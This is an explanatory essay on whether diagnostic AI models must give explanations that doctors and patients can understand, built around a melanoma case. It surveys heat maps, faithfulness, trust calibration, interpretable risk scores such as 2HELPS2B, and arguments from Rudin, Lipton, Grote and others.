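# Must a Model's Explanations Make Sense to Non-Experts? What a Doctor's Trust in a Diagnostic Model Requires

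## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

A diagnostic model is a trained program that takes patient data, such as an image, a health record or a written case description, and outputs a diagnosis or its probability. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people, sometimes including those who built the model, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Doctors, researchers and regulators disagree about whether a model that informs high-stakes decisions must provide explanations, and whether those explanations must make sense to non-experts, meaning anyone without training in machine learning. A consultant dermatologist is a non-expert in this sense, and so are most patients.

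Suppose a dermatologist examines a dark mole on a patient's back and is inclined to leave it and check again in three months. A diagnostic model then classifies an image of the mole, taken through a lighted magnifying lens called a dermatoscope, as a likely melanoma. Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, and in its early stages it looks much like a harmless mole. The dermatologist must decide whether to remove the mole now or wait.

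In a Federal Register order on software of this kind, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy and that a missed cancer can grow worse while treatment waits. The FDA treats the software strictly as an aid to a physician who already finds the lesion suspicious. One NHS region in England is giving such software a larger role. In *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that all 18 of the region's hospital trusts are adopting a model called DERM from autumn 2026, and that the NHS can discharge a patient whose lesion DERM classes as benign without a dermatologist ever seeing it.

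The output may be very short. DermaSensor, a device that measures light scattered back from the skin, displays "Investigate Further" and a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles that of malignant lesions, according to the product summary that Innolitics reproduces. The output may also be wrong. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) tested two leading language models and an older type of image-recognition network on 200 biopsied lesions. Each language model chose the correct diagnosis from six options 42% of the time, and the older network did so 62% of the time. Both language models judged one melanoma, on an ear, to be a harmless growth that needed no follow-up. A doctor who receives only a verdict has little basis for judging whether it is wrong, and an explanation seems to offer more.

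### Three audiences

A diagnostic model's explanations have at least three kinds of reader. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) lists developers, experts in the subject, and lay people affected by the output, such as patients.

The machine-learning specialist wants to know how the model works, mostly to find faults in it. An explanation in terms of network layers and training data is enough. The specialist may not know what a dermatologist looks for in a mole, so a demand that the model be "understandable to non-experts" does little to help the specialist. It requires the specialist to translate the model's workings and check that the translation still describes the model.

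The doctor has the opposite gap, with training in medicine but not in machine learning. A dermatologist needs an explanation in medical terms, with no simplification of the medicine, and it must cover the specific mole being examined, since the decision concerns that mole and not the model's average behaviour. The patient usually lacks both kinds of training. "Pseudopods at the lesion margin" may satisfy the dermatologist but mean nothing to the patient, who is more likely to ask why the doctor wants to remove the mole now and what would happen if they waited. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022), in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*, add that purpose matters as well as audience, since one reader asks why the algorithm gave this answer and another asks how to correct an error.

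Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, draws a related distinction between three kinds of explanation in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). Engineers' explanations describe how a model computes its output, causal explanations describe why the input leads to that output, and trust-inducing explanations give people what they need to use the model with confidence. Sometimes one explanation serves all three purposes. A standard equation for ten-year heart risk only multiplies and adds nine items such as age and blood pressure, several of which cause heart disease and some of which point to a treatment. In other cases, an explanation serves one purpose but not another. One model that predicted deaths in hospital used visits by a priest as an input. Those visits predict death well, and citing them accurately explains how the model reached its output, but a doctor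 looking for a medical cause might reject an accurate model after reading that explanation.

### Forms of explanation

The main forms look quite different from one another. Here is what each might offer the dermatologist in the melanoma case.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Heat map, or saliency map | A coloured overlay marks the lower left edge of the mole as the region that mattered most to the output. |
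| Feature weights | The patient's age adds six points to the estimated probability of melanoma, and the mole's small diameter takes off four. |
| Similar past cases | The screen shows the five stored images closest to this one, four of which turned out to be melanomas. |
| Named clinical concepts | The model lists grey patterns and black dots at the edge of the lesion, both recognised signs of melanoma. |
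| Counterfactual | If the mole had only one colour, the output would have been "benign". |
| Written reasons | A language model writes that the mole's asymmetry and recent growth suggest melanoma. |

Software can produce a heat map in several ways. One family of methods calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another method, LIME, hides different patches in many copies of the image, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple equation that predicts the output from which patches are visible. The heat map highlights the patches with the largest positive weights in that equation. Feature weights follow similar logic for records and tables. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) describes how the popular SHAP method starts from the model's average prediction and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature, so that the total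 exactly equals the prediction for this patient. A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would change the model's answer.

Heat maps are the most common kind of explanation in dermatology. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on skin cancer, and text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists in eight. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not why. If the highlighted patch contains both a suspicious streak and a surgical pen mark, the dermatologist cannot tell which one influenced the model. Chanda and colleagues built a model to address this problem. It looks for signs from a list that dermatologists recognise, outlines each one on the image, and reports melanoma when it finds at least two.

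A second distinction, which applies across the table, is between post hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward. An inherently interpretable model, such as the heart-risk equation, is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. Some designs fall in between. In the model that Chanda and colleagues built, anyone can follow the step from signs to diagnosis, but a neural network still performs the step from pixels to signs.

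### Faithful and aligned explanations

An explanation is faithful when it correctly reports what the model's output depended on, and aligned when it agrees with what experts in the subject already believe. Much of the literature calls alignment "plausibility." *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing people find an explanation. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure it by how closely the model's highlights resemble highlights that people drew.

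Either property can occur without the other. Suppose someone drew an ink mark beside the mole before photographing it. Doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so in the training images such marks mostly appeared next to melanomas, and the model's output has come to depend on the ink. The ink is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. A heat map that highlighted the mole's ragged border would be aligned, because the dermatologist would have pointed to the same border, but unfaithful, because the border did not drive the output. A heat map that highlighted the ink would be faithful but not aligned. It would look like the worse explanation, but only it would give the dermatologist a reason to disregard the result.

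Something close to this happened when Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, spent half an hour showing a dermatologist the heat maps of a melanoma model. Where the highlights fell on the lesion, the dermatologist warmed to the model. After seeing how many images had highlights on background skin or on stray objects in the picture, the verdict was "I would discard the model." The same work gives alignment an exact measure. Let *G* be the set of pixels that a person marked as the lesion and *S* the set that the heat map highlights. Then

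IoU = |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G* ∪ *S*|,

the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the lesion covers 1,000 pixels, the heat map 800, and they share 600, the score is 600/1,200, or 0.5. A score of 1 means a perfect match. But the formula contains nothing about the model's workings except what the heat map method reports, so a high score is compatible with a heat map that is simply wrong. Boggust and colleagues treat that as a separate problem.

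Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires an experiment on the model. The usual one is erasure, in which researchers hide the regions that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Chanda and colleagues did a version of this by scrambling the highlighted pixels. Judging that an explanation looks sensible is no substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a person who could recognize a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, and want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness.

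Written explanations have the same weakness, perhaps in a worse form, because fluent prose is persuasive. The distinction between convincing and faithful explanations is still standard for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the warning that a coherent and convincing explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output.

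### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is an attitude towards a model, while reliance is acting on its output, whether or not one trusts it. The dermatologist might distrust the melanoma report and still remove the mole because leaving it in place feels too risky. When the NHS discharges a patient based on DERM's output, it relies on the model even though no dermatologist has formed a view of that result.

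Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the model is to be right. One way it can be miscalibrated is over-reliance, also called automation bias, in which people follow a wrong output. The FDA's order lists this among the ways of misusing a device. How far a doctor should defer to the model also depends on the doctor's expertise. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes a study in which a recent model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists.

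Trust, reliance and calibration can change separately. Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians diagnose images of moles and melanomas, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, then with its explanations as well. Adding explanations raised the clinicians' trust scores by 17.5%. Their diagnoses matched the model's 79.5% of the time, up from 77.1%, which suggests slightly more reliance, though some of those matches would have occurred without any model. Calibration showed no sign of improving. The clinicians could see when the model was unsure, but their average trust was 6.95 for its confident outputs and 6.96 for its uncertain ones. A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to whether it is right, but well-calibrated trust should still take it into account. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that chance could explain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma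 diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, found a gain of 2.8 percentage points.

### Lipton's complaint

Much of this research assumes that doctors demand explanations. The computer scientist Lipton (2017) opens *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* with an invented speech by a researcher who cannot deploy a working cancer model because doctors insist on knowing the reasons for its predictions. Lipton had heard versions of this speech at many conferences. He complains that researchers who make this argument rarely consult doctors, and that "few have bothered to ask what precisely they do want".

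As a result, Lipton thinks, researchers offer solutions to problems that nobody has defined. Some papers call a model interpretable because it is simple, others because each of its parameters has an intuitive meaning, and some offer only an attractive picture as proof. He wants researchers to find out what the people affected will not accept and what they want instead, and then to ask whether those wants are reasonable and whether current methods can meet them. Some wants cannot be met. For example, if borrowers insisted that a lending model understand what a loan is, no explanation technique would help, because the model does not understand it.

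Lipton is equally impatient with those who dismiss the whole enterprise on the grounds that human decisions are not interpretable either, and that since people trust doctors anyway, they should not ask more of machines. He replies that everyone at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected it to lead to a trip to California, and that hardly anyone who denies human explanation stops asking other people for reasons. His reply establishes that doctors can explain decisions by reference to how bodies and diseases work, which a simple equation cannot do, however easy it is to read. It does not establish that a doctor's stated reasons are faithful, since he grants that people lie and leave things out.

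The paper is a short polemic based on its author's experience rather than a survey. Later counts support part of its argument. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found that 128 (0.7%) reported any kind of study with people. That figure depends on a keyword search across a very broad literature; a narrower review cited by Röber and colleagues found user evaluations in about a fifth of some 300 papers. Testing a finished method on people also differs from asking them beforehand what they need, though a few groups, including Röber and colleagues, have since interviewed clinicians.

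### Two questions

Lipton's demand for a definite purpose divides the subject into two questions. The first is what people are owed. The patient may have a claim to know why a doctor removed part of their skin, and the doctor responsible for the decision may have a claim not to act on grounds that nobody can show them. These are matters of ethics and law, and they could hold even if the model were never wrong. The second question, which experiments can answer, is what makes reliance safe, meaning under what conditions dermatologists who use the model miss fewer melanomas and remove fewer harmless moles.

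Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary text classifier whose explanations are all false but still help its users. Its heat maps highlight random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, follow the system when they see them, and make better decisions. A medical version would make reliance safer but give a false answer to any patient who asked for the reason. Conversely, a hospital could give a patient a complete and honest account of how a simple equation arrived at "melanoma", and the equation could still be wrong about half the moles it scored.

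## Why might an explanation have to make sense to someone untrained in machine learning?

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical models must be explainable, and found no consensus and no movement towards one over time. Four arguments for requiring explanations stand out. Three are about what people are owed, and rest on a doctor's responsibility, a patient's consent and a patient's ability to contest a decision. The fourth is that explanations improve safety by letting doctors catch a model's errors. Some of these arguments require a faithful account of the model, but others require only clinical reasons, which a doctor might supply without knowing how the model works.

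### Responsibility

The dermatologist who removes a mole, or leaves it, answers for the result.

1. A doctor who answers for a decision must be able to judge the grounds for it.
2. When a doctor relies on a model's output, that output is among the grounds.
3. A doctor without machine-learning training can judge the output only if it comes with reasons in medical terms.

Therefore a model that doctors rely on must give reasons in medical terms.

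The third premise is open to doubt, because doctors are already responsible for decisions that rely on things they cannot explain. Few doctors could describe how a CT scanner builds its image. Doctors also prescribe paracetamol and metformin, whose workings researchers only partly understand, and judge both drugs by their record in trials. Perhaps they could judge a model the same way.

Defenders of the argument reply that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows what the prescription is based on. If the trials included hardly anyone of the patient's age or ethnicity, for example, the doctor can decide against the drug. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can do the same with a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. That seems right, and it requires the developer to publish those people's characteristics, which is much easier than explaining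 each output.

The argument is stronger when doctor and model disagree. The philosopher Thomas Grote points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) that doctors who do not know whether a model's predictors fit medical knowledge cannot tell when to override it. Suppose the dermatologist thinks the mole is harmless and the model reports melanoma. The dermatologist can defend removing the mole without any account of the model, because early melanoma is easy to miss, the model has found most melanomas in tests, and the operation is minor. Leaving the mole is harder to defend, and it would help to know whether the model responded to something on the mole that the dermatologist had overlooked or to a pen mark beside it. Only a faithful account of the model could show which.

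### Catching errors

1. Every model is wrong about some patients, and sometimes the evidence of the error is a fact that the model lacked or misused.
2. Often only the person at the bedside has that fact.
3. That person can make use of it only by knowing, in familiar terms, what the output depended on.

Therefore the person at the bedside must be able to learn, in familiar terms, what the output depended on.

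In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US judges use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. Its score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. A judge who thinks the score already includes it will not consider it separately.

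One objection is that people may use explanations badly. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell a model's accurate predictions from its inaccurate ones, and Grote warns that explanations add to a doctor's mental load and so may cause mistakes. We need experiments to find out how often doctors catch errors. But even a low rate would show only that explanations are not sufficient, not that doctors could catch the same errors without them.

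Often the doctor needs only a list of the model's inputs rather than an explanation of its output. If a model receives only a photograph, the dermatologist already knows that it did not use the patient's remark that the mole has doubled in size since spring. A faithful explanation becomes necessary when the input itself contains something misleading, such as an ink mark in the photograph, because the model may or may not have used it. The doctor's own clinical reasons cannot replace that explanation.

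### Rudin's proposal

One way to get a faithful account is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models, and that adding explanations to black boxes is a mistake. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user does not know which those are. Even an explanation that reproduces every output may use different features.

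Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, which is that they are more accurate. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, especially when the data are a table of meaningful facts about each case. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms the team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from models it could read, which helped it find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

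Rudin therefore suggests a rule under which nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) places the burden of proof on the deployer and predicts that black boxes would then rarely qualify. A weaker version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more expert labour to build, and that companies would struggle to make money from a formula that anyone can copy.

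### A score that a doctor can add up

The 2HELPS2B score is an example of such a model. Some critically ill patients have seizures with no outward sign, which doctors can detect only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, so hospitals need to know whom to monitor and for how long. A team including Struck, Ustun and Rudin built the score from 5,427 recordings and described it in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017). Their software searched for the formula that best fitted the data while using at most six items and only whole-number points.

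A doctor might see a patient who is confused after a head injury and had a seizure some years ago. The EEG shows sharp waves on one side of the brain, repeating about once a second.

| Item | Points if present | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be short seizures | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating waves on one side, or independently on both sides | 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
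| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 0 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 | 0 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** |

The doctor then looks up the total. The predicted risk of a seizure is under 5% for no points, 12% for one, 27% for two, 50% for three, 73% for four and 88% for five. These figures follow from a short formula, in which *s* is the total:

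risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − *s*)).

For this patient the formula gives 1/(1 + 2.718), or 27%. Each further point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres. Among those with two points, 34% had seizures, somewhat more than predicted. They recommend monitoring such patients for at least 24 hours, but only one hour for patients who score zero and have no seizure in that hour. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the score to routine recordings, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. Higher scores were again associated with more seizures, though very few recordings scored four or more.

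The simpler score performed slightly worse than a more complex model. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has a seizure above a random patient who does not. The six-item score reached 0.819, and an unrestricted model with 21 variables reached 0.837. The doctors involved were willing to accept a slightly lower AUC for an even shorter score. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), by Ustun and Rudin, describes a later version with only four items and an AUC of 0.801. The team left out a fifth item that would have raised the AUC to 0.816 but could have made the score slower to work out. The doctors also insisted that no version could treat an earlier seizure as lowering the risk, so the score agrees with medical knowledge partly because its designers required it to.

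The error-catching argument is most persuasive if the patient's family then mentions that the patient drank heavily until three days ago. Alcohol withdrawal can cause seizures, and the score doesn't include it, so the doctor knows to treat 27% as too low. With a black box that used the patient's entire record, the doctor could not tell whether the result already accounted for the drinking.

But the score is simple partly because someone with long training has already done the difficult work of deciding which patterns are present in the EEG. A model that classifies a photograph of a mole, however, has to start from the pixels.

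### Grote's objections

Grote doubts that simple models can replace complex ones for tasks like that. The breakthrough studies in which models matched specialists at reading medical images all used deep neural networks, and he thinks a regression formula or a decision tree is unlikely to equal such a network where it does extremely well. Rudin denies that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but her claim is based on the evidence so far, and a more accurate black box could refute it for any particular task.

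Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring a model to be explainable can never improve accuracy. Explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. That is true, but the two could be equally accurate. A hospital also can only choose from models that have been built, and the most accurate of those may well be explainable.

Simple models may also be harder to understand than they look. A decision tree with enough branches is hard to follow as a whole, and Grote cites research in which people missed faults even in quite simple models because they were shown too much information. He also finds the line between built-in and added-on explanations blurry. A developer can build a map of important regions into the last layers of a network or add it on top, and it is not obvious why the built-in map should be more faithful.

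Grote's test case is a mammography model that Rudin helped to develop. It compares parts of a new image with typical tumour edges learned from radiologists' markings. Radiologists achieved an AUC of 0.91, and the model scored about seven points lower. Grote found no comparison with an unrestricted network, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from the interpretable design. He still favours hybrids of this kind. He would choose a model whose behaviour doctors understand reasonably well and which stays stable across hospitals over one that performs brilliantly in some settings and fails badly in others. He disputes the idea that medical models can usually be simple, but he shares much of Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations.

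### Consent

1. A patient's consent to a plan is valid only if the patient can learn the grounds for it.
2. If the plan rests on an output that nobody can explain, nobody can tell the patient the grounds.

Therefore a patient cannot validly consent to such a plan.

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch illustrate this with a case that Gerdes (2024) retells in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*. A black-box model with proven accuracy ranks the removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor cannot say why it ranks above the alternatives, so they cannot discuss whether the reasons for the ranking matter to her.

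Opponents reply that consent has never required patients to know how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen add that patients routinely consent to treatment for idiopathic diseases, whose cause nobody knows. They also argue that if the doctor has other medical knowledge that bears on the choice, the doctor can use it to explain the plan, and if not, the doctor could not assess the model's explanation anyway.

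Neither point is decisive. A doctor who diagnoses an idiopathic disease doesn't know what caused it, but can still justify the diagnosis by describing the symptoms and listing the tests that ruled out other conditions. The dilemma also leaves out reasons that a doctor would not have thought of but would recognise as good ones on hearing them. In the breast cancer case, such a reason might be an inherited gene variant that raises the risk of a second tumour in the other breast.

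However, patients often want to know something else. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, describe three interests that may lie behind a patient's questions. A patient facing a serious choice may want to know how certain the diagnosis is. A patient who expected a different diagnosis wants to know why the doctor rejected it. A suspicious patient may worry about a company's commercial interests, or about whether staff know how to use the model. A list of the features that influenced the model answers none of these questions fully. It rarely shows why another diagnosis is less likely, and it contains no information about commercial interests.

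Grote likewise thinks that explanations of individual outputs would burden patients, who instead need general information about how the model performs. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, imagines a radiologist whose screen shows an 87% probability of cancer and a heat map. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist has no answer. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the model recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Even this may be hard to convey, since 22% to 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need.

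Consent therefore depends mainly on clinical reasons and on facts about the model's performance. The reasons must be the ones the doctor based the decision on. If the doctor would have recommended a smaller operation without the model, giving the patient textbook reasons for the larger one conceals what changed the doctor's mind.

### What patients and the public prefer

People who have thought about the matter seem willing to give up explanations for accuracy in medicine, which suggests that patients can reasonably agree to a plan without understanding the model. In 2021, van der Veer and colleagues reported on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three systems, the most accurate of which gave no explanation. They favoured accuracy for two medical tasks, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. For hiring and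 criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy.

A Danish survey, also from 2021, appears to suggest the opposite. Ploug and colleagues asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary hospital systems, and inferred from the choices how much each feature mattered. A doctor's final responsibility for treatment carried 46.8% of the total weight, explainability 27.3% and testing for discrimination 14.8%. Accuracy carried less weight than these three. Gerdes cites another study in which people wanted to know when AI had been used and wanted a human to make the final decision.

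These results conflict less than they seem to. In a choice survey, a feature's weight depends partly on how much it varies between the options. The jurors faced a direct trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and had days to discuss it. Neither the respondents nor the jurors were patients deciding about their own treatment. Still, the jury results are evidence against the claim that informed people would refuse to rely on an unexplained diagnosis. The Danish respondents valued explanations, but they cared most about having a doctor who is responsible for the decision, which supports the argument from responsibility more than the argument from consent.

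### Contestation

1. A person whom a decision may harm is entitled to challenge it.
2. An effective challenge requires reasons that the person can understand and dispute.

Therefore people subject to a model's decisions are owed reasons that they can understand and dispute.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on similar grounds. She argues that to speak up for their own interests, people need to know the rules by which institutions judge them and how those rules led to a particular decision. Whether the law grants patients such a right is a separate question.

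Ploug and Holm support a right to contest a model's diagnosis but doubt that explanations of the model would help much. Most patients who object think something is wrong in their own case, and they may need a second opinion instead. Ploug and Holm had earlier proposed telling patients about the data a model uses, its possible biases, its accuracy and its role in the decision. Gerdes objects that even patients who know some data science could not judge whether a clinical dataset was sound, though she allows that some patients might manage. She thinks the proposal would serve hospital evaluators better. In 15 focus groups with 87 participants, members of the public recognised that biased data could preserve existing biases in healthcare.

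An explanation can still expose a mistake that only the patient would notice. Ploug and Holm give the example of a patient who learns that a diagnosis usually depends on a certain test and knows they never had it. The patient can use this to challenge the diagnosis only if the explanation is faithful. If it merely cites a test that doctors would expect to matter, the patient may dispute something the model never used.

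When a doctor makes the decision, the patient can ask for the doctor's reasons and dispute them. Blackman and Veerapen complain that supporters of explainability often overlook this and write as if every black box acted alone. But some models nearly do, and a patient whom the NHS discharges based on DERM's output may have no dermatologist's reasons to dispute. The NHS could give that patient a faithful explanation of the output or have a dermatologist examine the mole, and a patient who fears cancer would probably prefer the examination.

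## Is proven accuracy enough without an explanation?

A patient who prefers an examination to an explanation mostly wants the right diagnosis. If a model has been right about thousands of earlier patients, perhaps a dermatologist can rely on it without knowing how it works. Several philosophers, doctors and computer scientists defend this view, and some add that requiring explanations would do harm.

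### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

Grote credits the philosopher Alex John London with first proposing this view for medical models, in 2019. London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They had good evidence that it worked, and waiting to learn the mechanism would not have helped patients.

Medical theories have sometimes been a worse guide than results. Surgeons long preferred the most extensive operation for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. This was plausible, but a series of clinical trials showed that it was false. Researchers also expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one large trial early because participants taking it with a form of vitamin A were developing more cancer and dying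 at a higher rate than the others.

London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing deserves more weight than explanation. A neural network learns associations, so even a complete account of what it learned might not help a doctor understand the disease or choose a treatment. And if a hospital picks a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. But London does not think a good score is enough to justify using a model. Hospitals should use it only for the specific task researchers tested it on, and the tests should cover varied settings and include trials that compare the model with current care and measure patients' health.

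That last condition matters because a more accurate model does not always help patients more. Doctors decide which outputs to follow, and they might make better use of a slightly less accurate model if the reasons it gave helped them notice its mistakes. A trial that measured patients' health would detect this benefit, but a comparison of the two models' accuracy would not.

### Reliabilism

Most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how, and they are still justified in believing that the friend is there. According to the theory of reliabilism, this is because a belief is justified if the process behind it usually leads to true beliefs, whether or not the person understands the process. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this theory to an imagined program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff are justified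 in trusting a dose if the program gets doses right most of the time.

Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result depends on the core of the model or only on some simplification, look at how well similar methods have worked, and draw on the judgement of subject experts.

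Durán and Jongsma also argue against post hoc explanations. A heat map that explains a melanoma model's output comes from a second program, so the dermatologist needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly. A third program that explained the second would need the same justification. The argument doesn't apply to a score that a doctor can add up by hand, because no second program is involved. A third program isn't necessary for heat maps either, because researchers can test a heat map by hiding the regions it highlights, and so establish its reliability in much the same way as they would the model's.

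Even a justified belief does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that reliably detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. For safety's sake, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. A program that recommends treatments may make such a choice without showing it to the doctor. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that a recommendation of chemotherapy may contain assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient can examine. Reliability therefore does more to justify using a program's diagnosis than using its treatment recommendation.

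Grote complains that Durán and Jongsma's formal definition requires only that a reliable system be right more often than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a poor model would count as reliable. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán says that a reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and treats this as a tendency rather than a record of past results. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adopts the same idea, describing a process as reliable when it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it.

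Durán also denies that high accuracy is enough. Two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them from everyone else, and reported an AUC of 0.954. According to Durán, nobody would be justified in believing that a stranger was a criminal because of this network's output. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, but the network's only input was photographs of faces. Durán therefore wants evidence beyond accuracy that an algorithm fits established science and has survived scrutiny by other researchers. This version of reliabilism doesn't support the claim that proven accuracy is enough, but it still doesn't require anyone to explain individual outputs.

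### Testing instead of explaining

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar practical conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, without relying on a theory of knowledge. They argue that the explanation methods available in 2021 are unlikely to give doctors good grounds for trusting a model's decision about an individual patient, or to reduce bias in such decisions. They recommend that developers instead validate their models rigorously, both internally and externally. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as the training data who were left out of training. External validation tests it on patients from places or times not included in the training data. Ghassemi and colleagues caution against requiring explanations for clinical use, but their argument could weaken as explanation methods improve.

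In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can leave a doctor worse off than no explanation. Like Rudin, they warn that the reasons given may not be what the output depended on. The doctor then has "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation. If the model makes a mistake, an inaccurate explanation can mislead the people investigating it.

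Babic and colleagues do not apply this to every medical decision. For a network that detects irregular heartbeats, they think accuracy matters much more than understanding. But if a hospital used a model to decide which patients got one of a few dialysis machines, fairness would require rules that everyone could examine in advance, so Babic and colleagues would choose an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate.

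Babic and colleagues compare diagnostic models with approved drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, and trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts examined it. But they also report that most AI-based devices had so far reached the US market because the FDA found them substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without any clinical trial. A doctor who trusted such a device just because the FDA had cleared it would often have been assuming evidence that did not exist. Babic and colleagues want regulators to require more trials of how models perform when their intended users work with them, at least for riskier devices.

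The computer scientist Max Shen goes further. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that the ability to run a model at will is both. Trust, in this account, is always trust that a model will do a particular thing, such as find at least 90% of the melanomas among a clinic's patients. Its trustworthiness is

P(the model does this | the evidence about its behaviour),

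the probability that it will succeed given everything known about how it behaves.

People can come to trust a model without interpretability by observing how reliably it works. Patients with a new pacemaker, for example, check their own pulse at first and gradually stop as they come to trust the device. Interpretability is also not sufficient for trust, because a dermatologist could follow every step of a simple model and still not know how often it was right about the clinic's patients. Shen grants that interpretability can reduce the amount of test data people need and can help when nobody has specified exactly what the model must do.

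The melanoma case shows how much a doctor can learn by running a model. A dermatologist who suspects that the output depends on the ink beside the mole can wipe off the ink, take another photograph and run the model again. If the output changes from "melanoma" to "benign", the dermatologist doesn't need a heat map to confirm the suspicion. But the dermatologist has to suspect the ink first, and even unlimited access to a model does not reveal which experiments to try.

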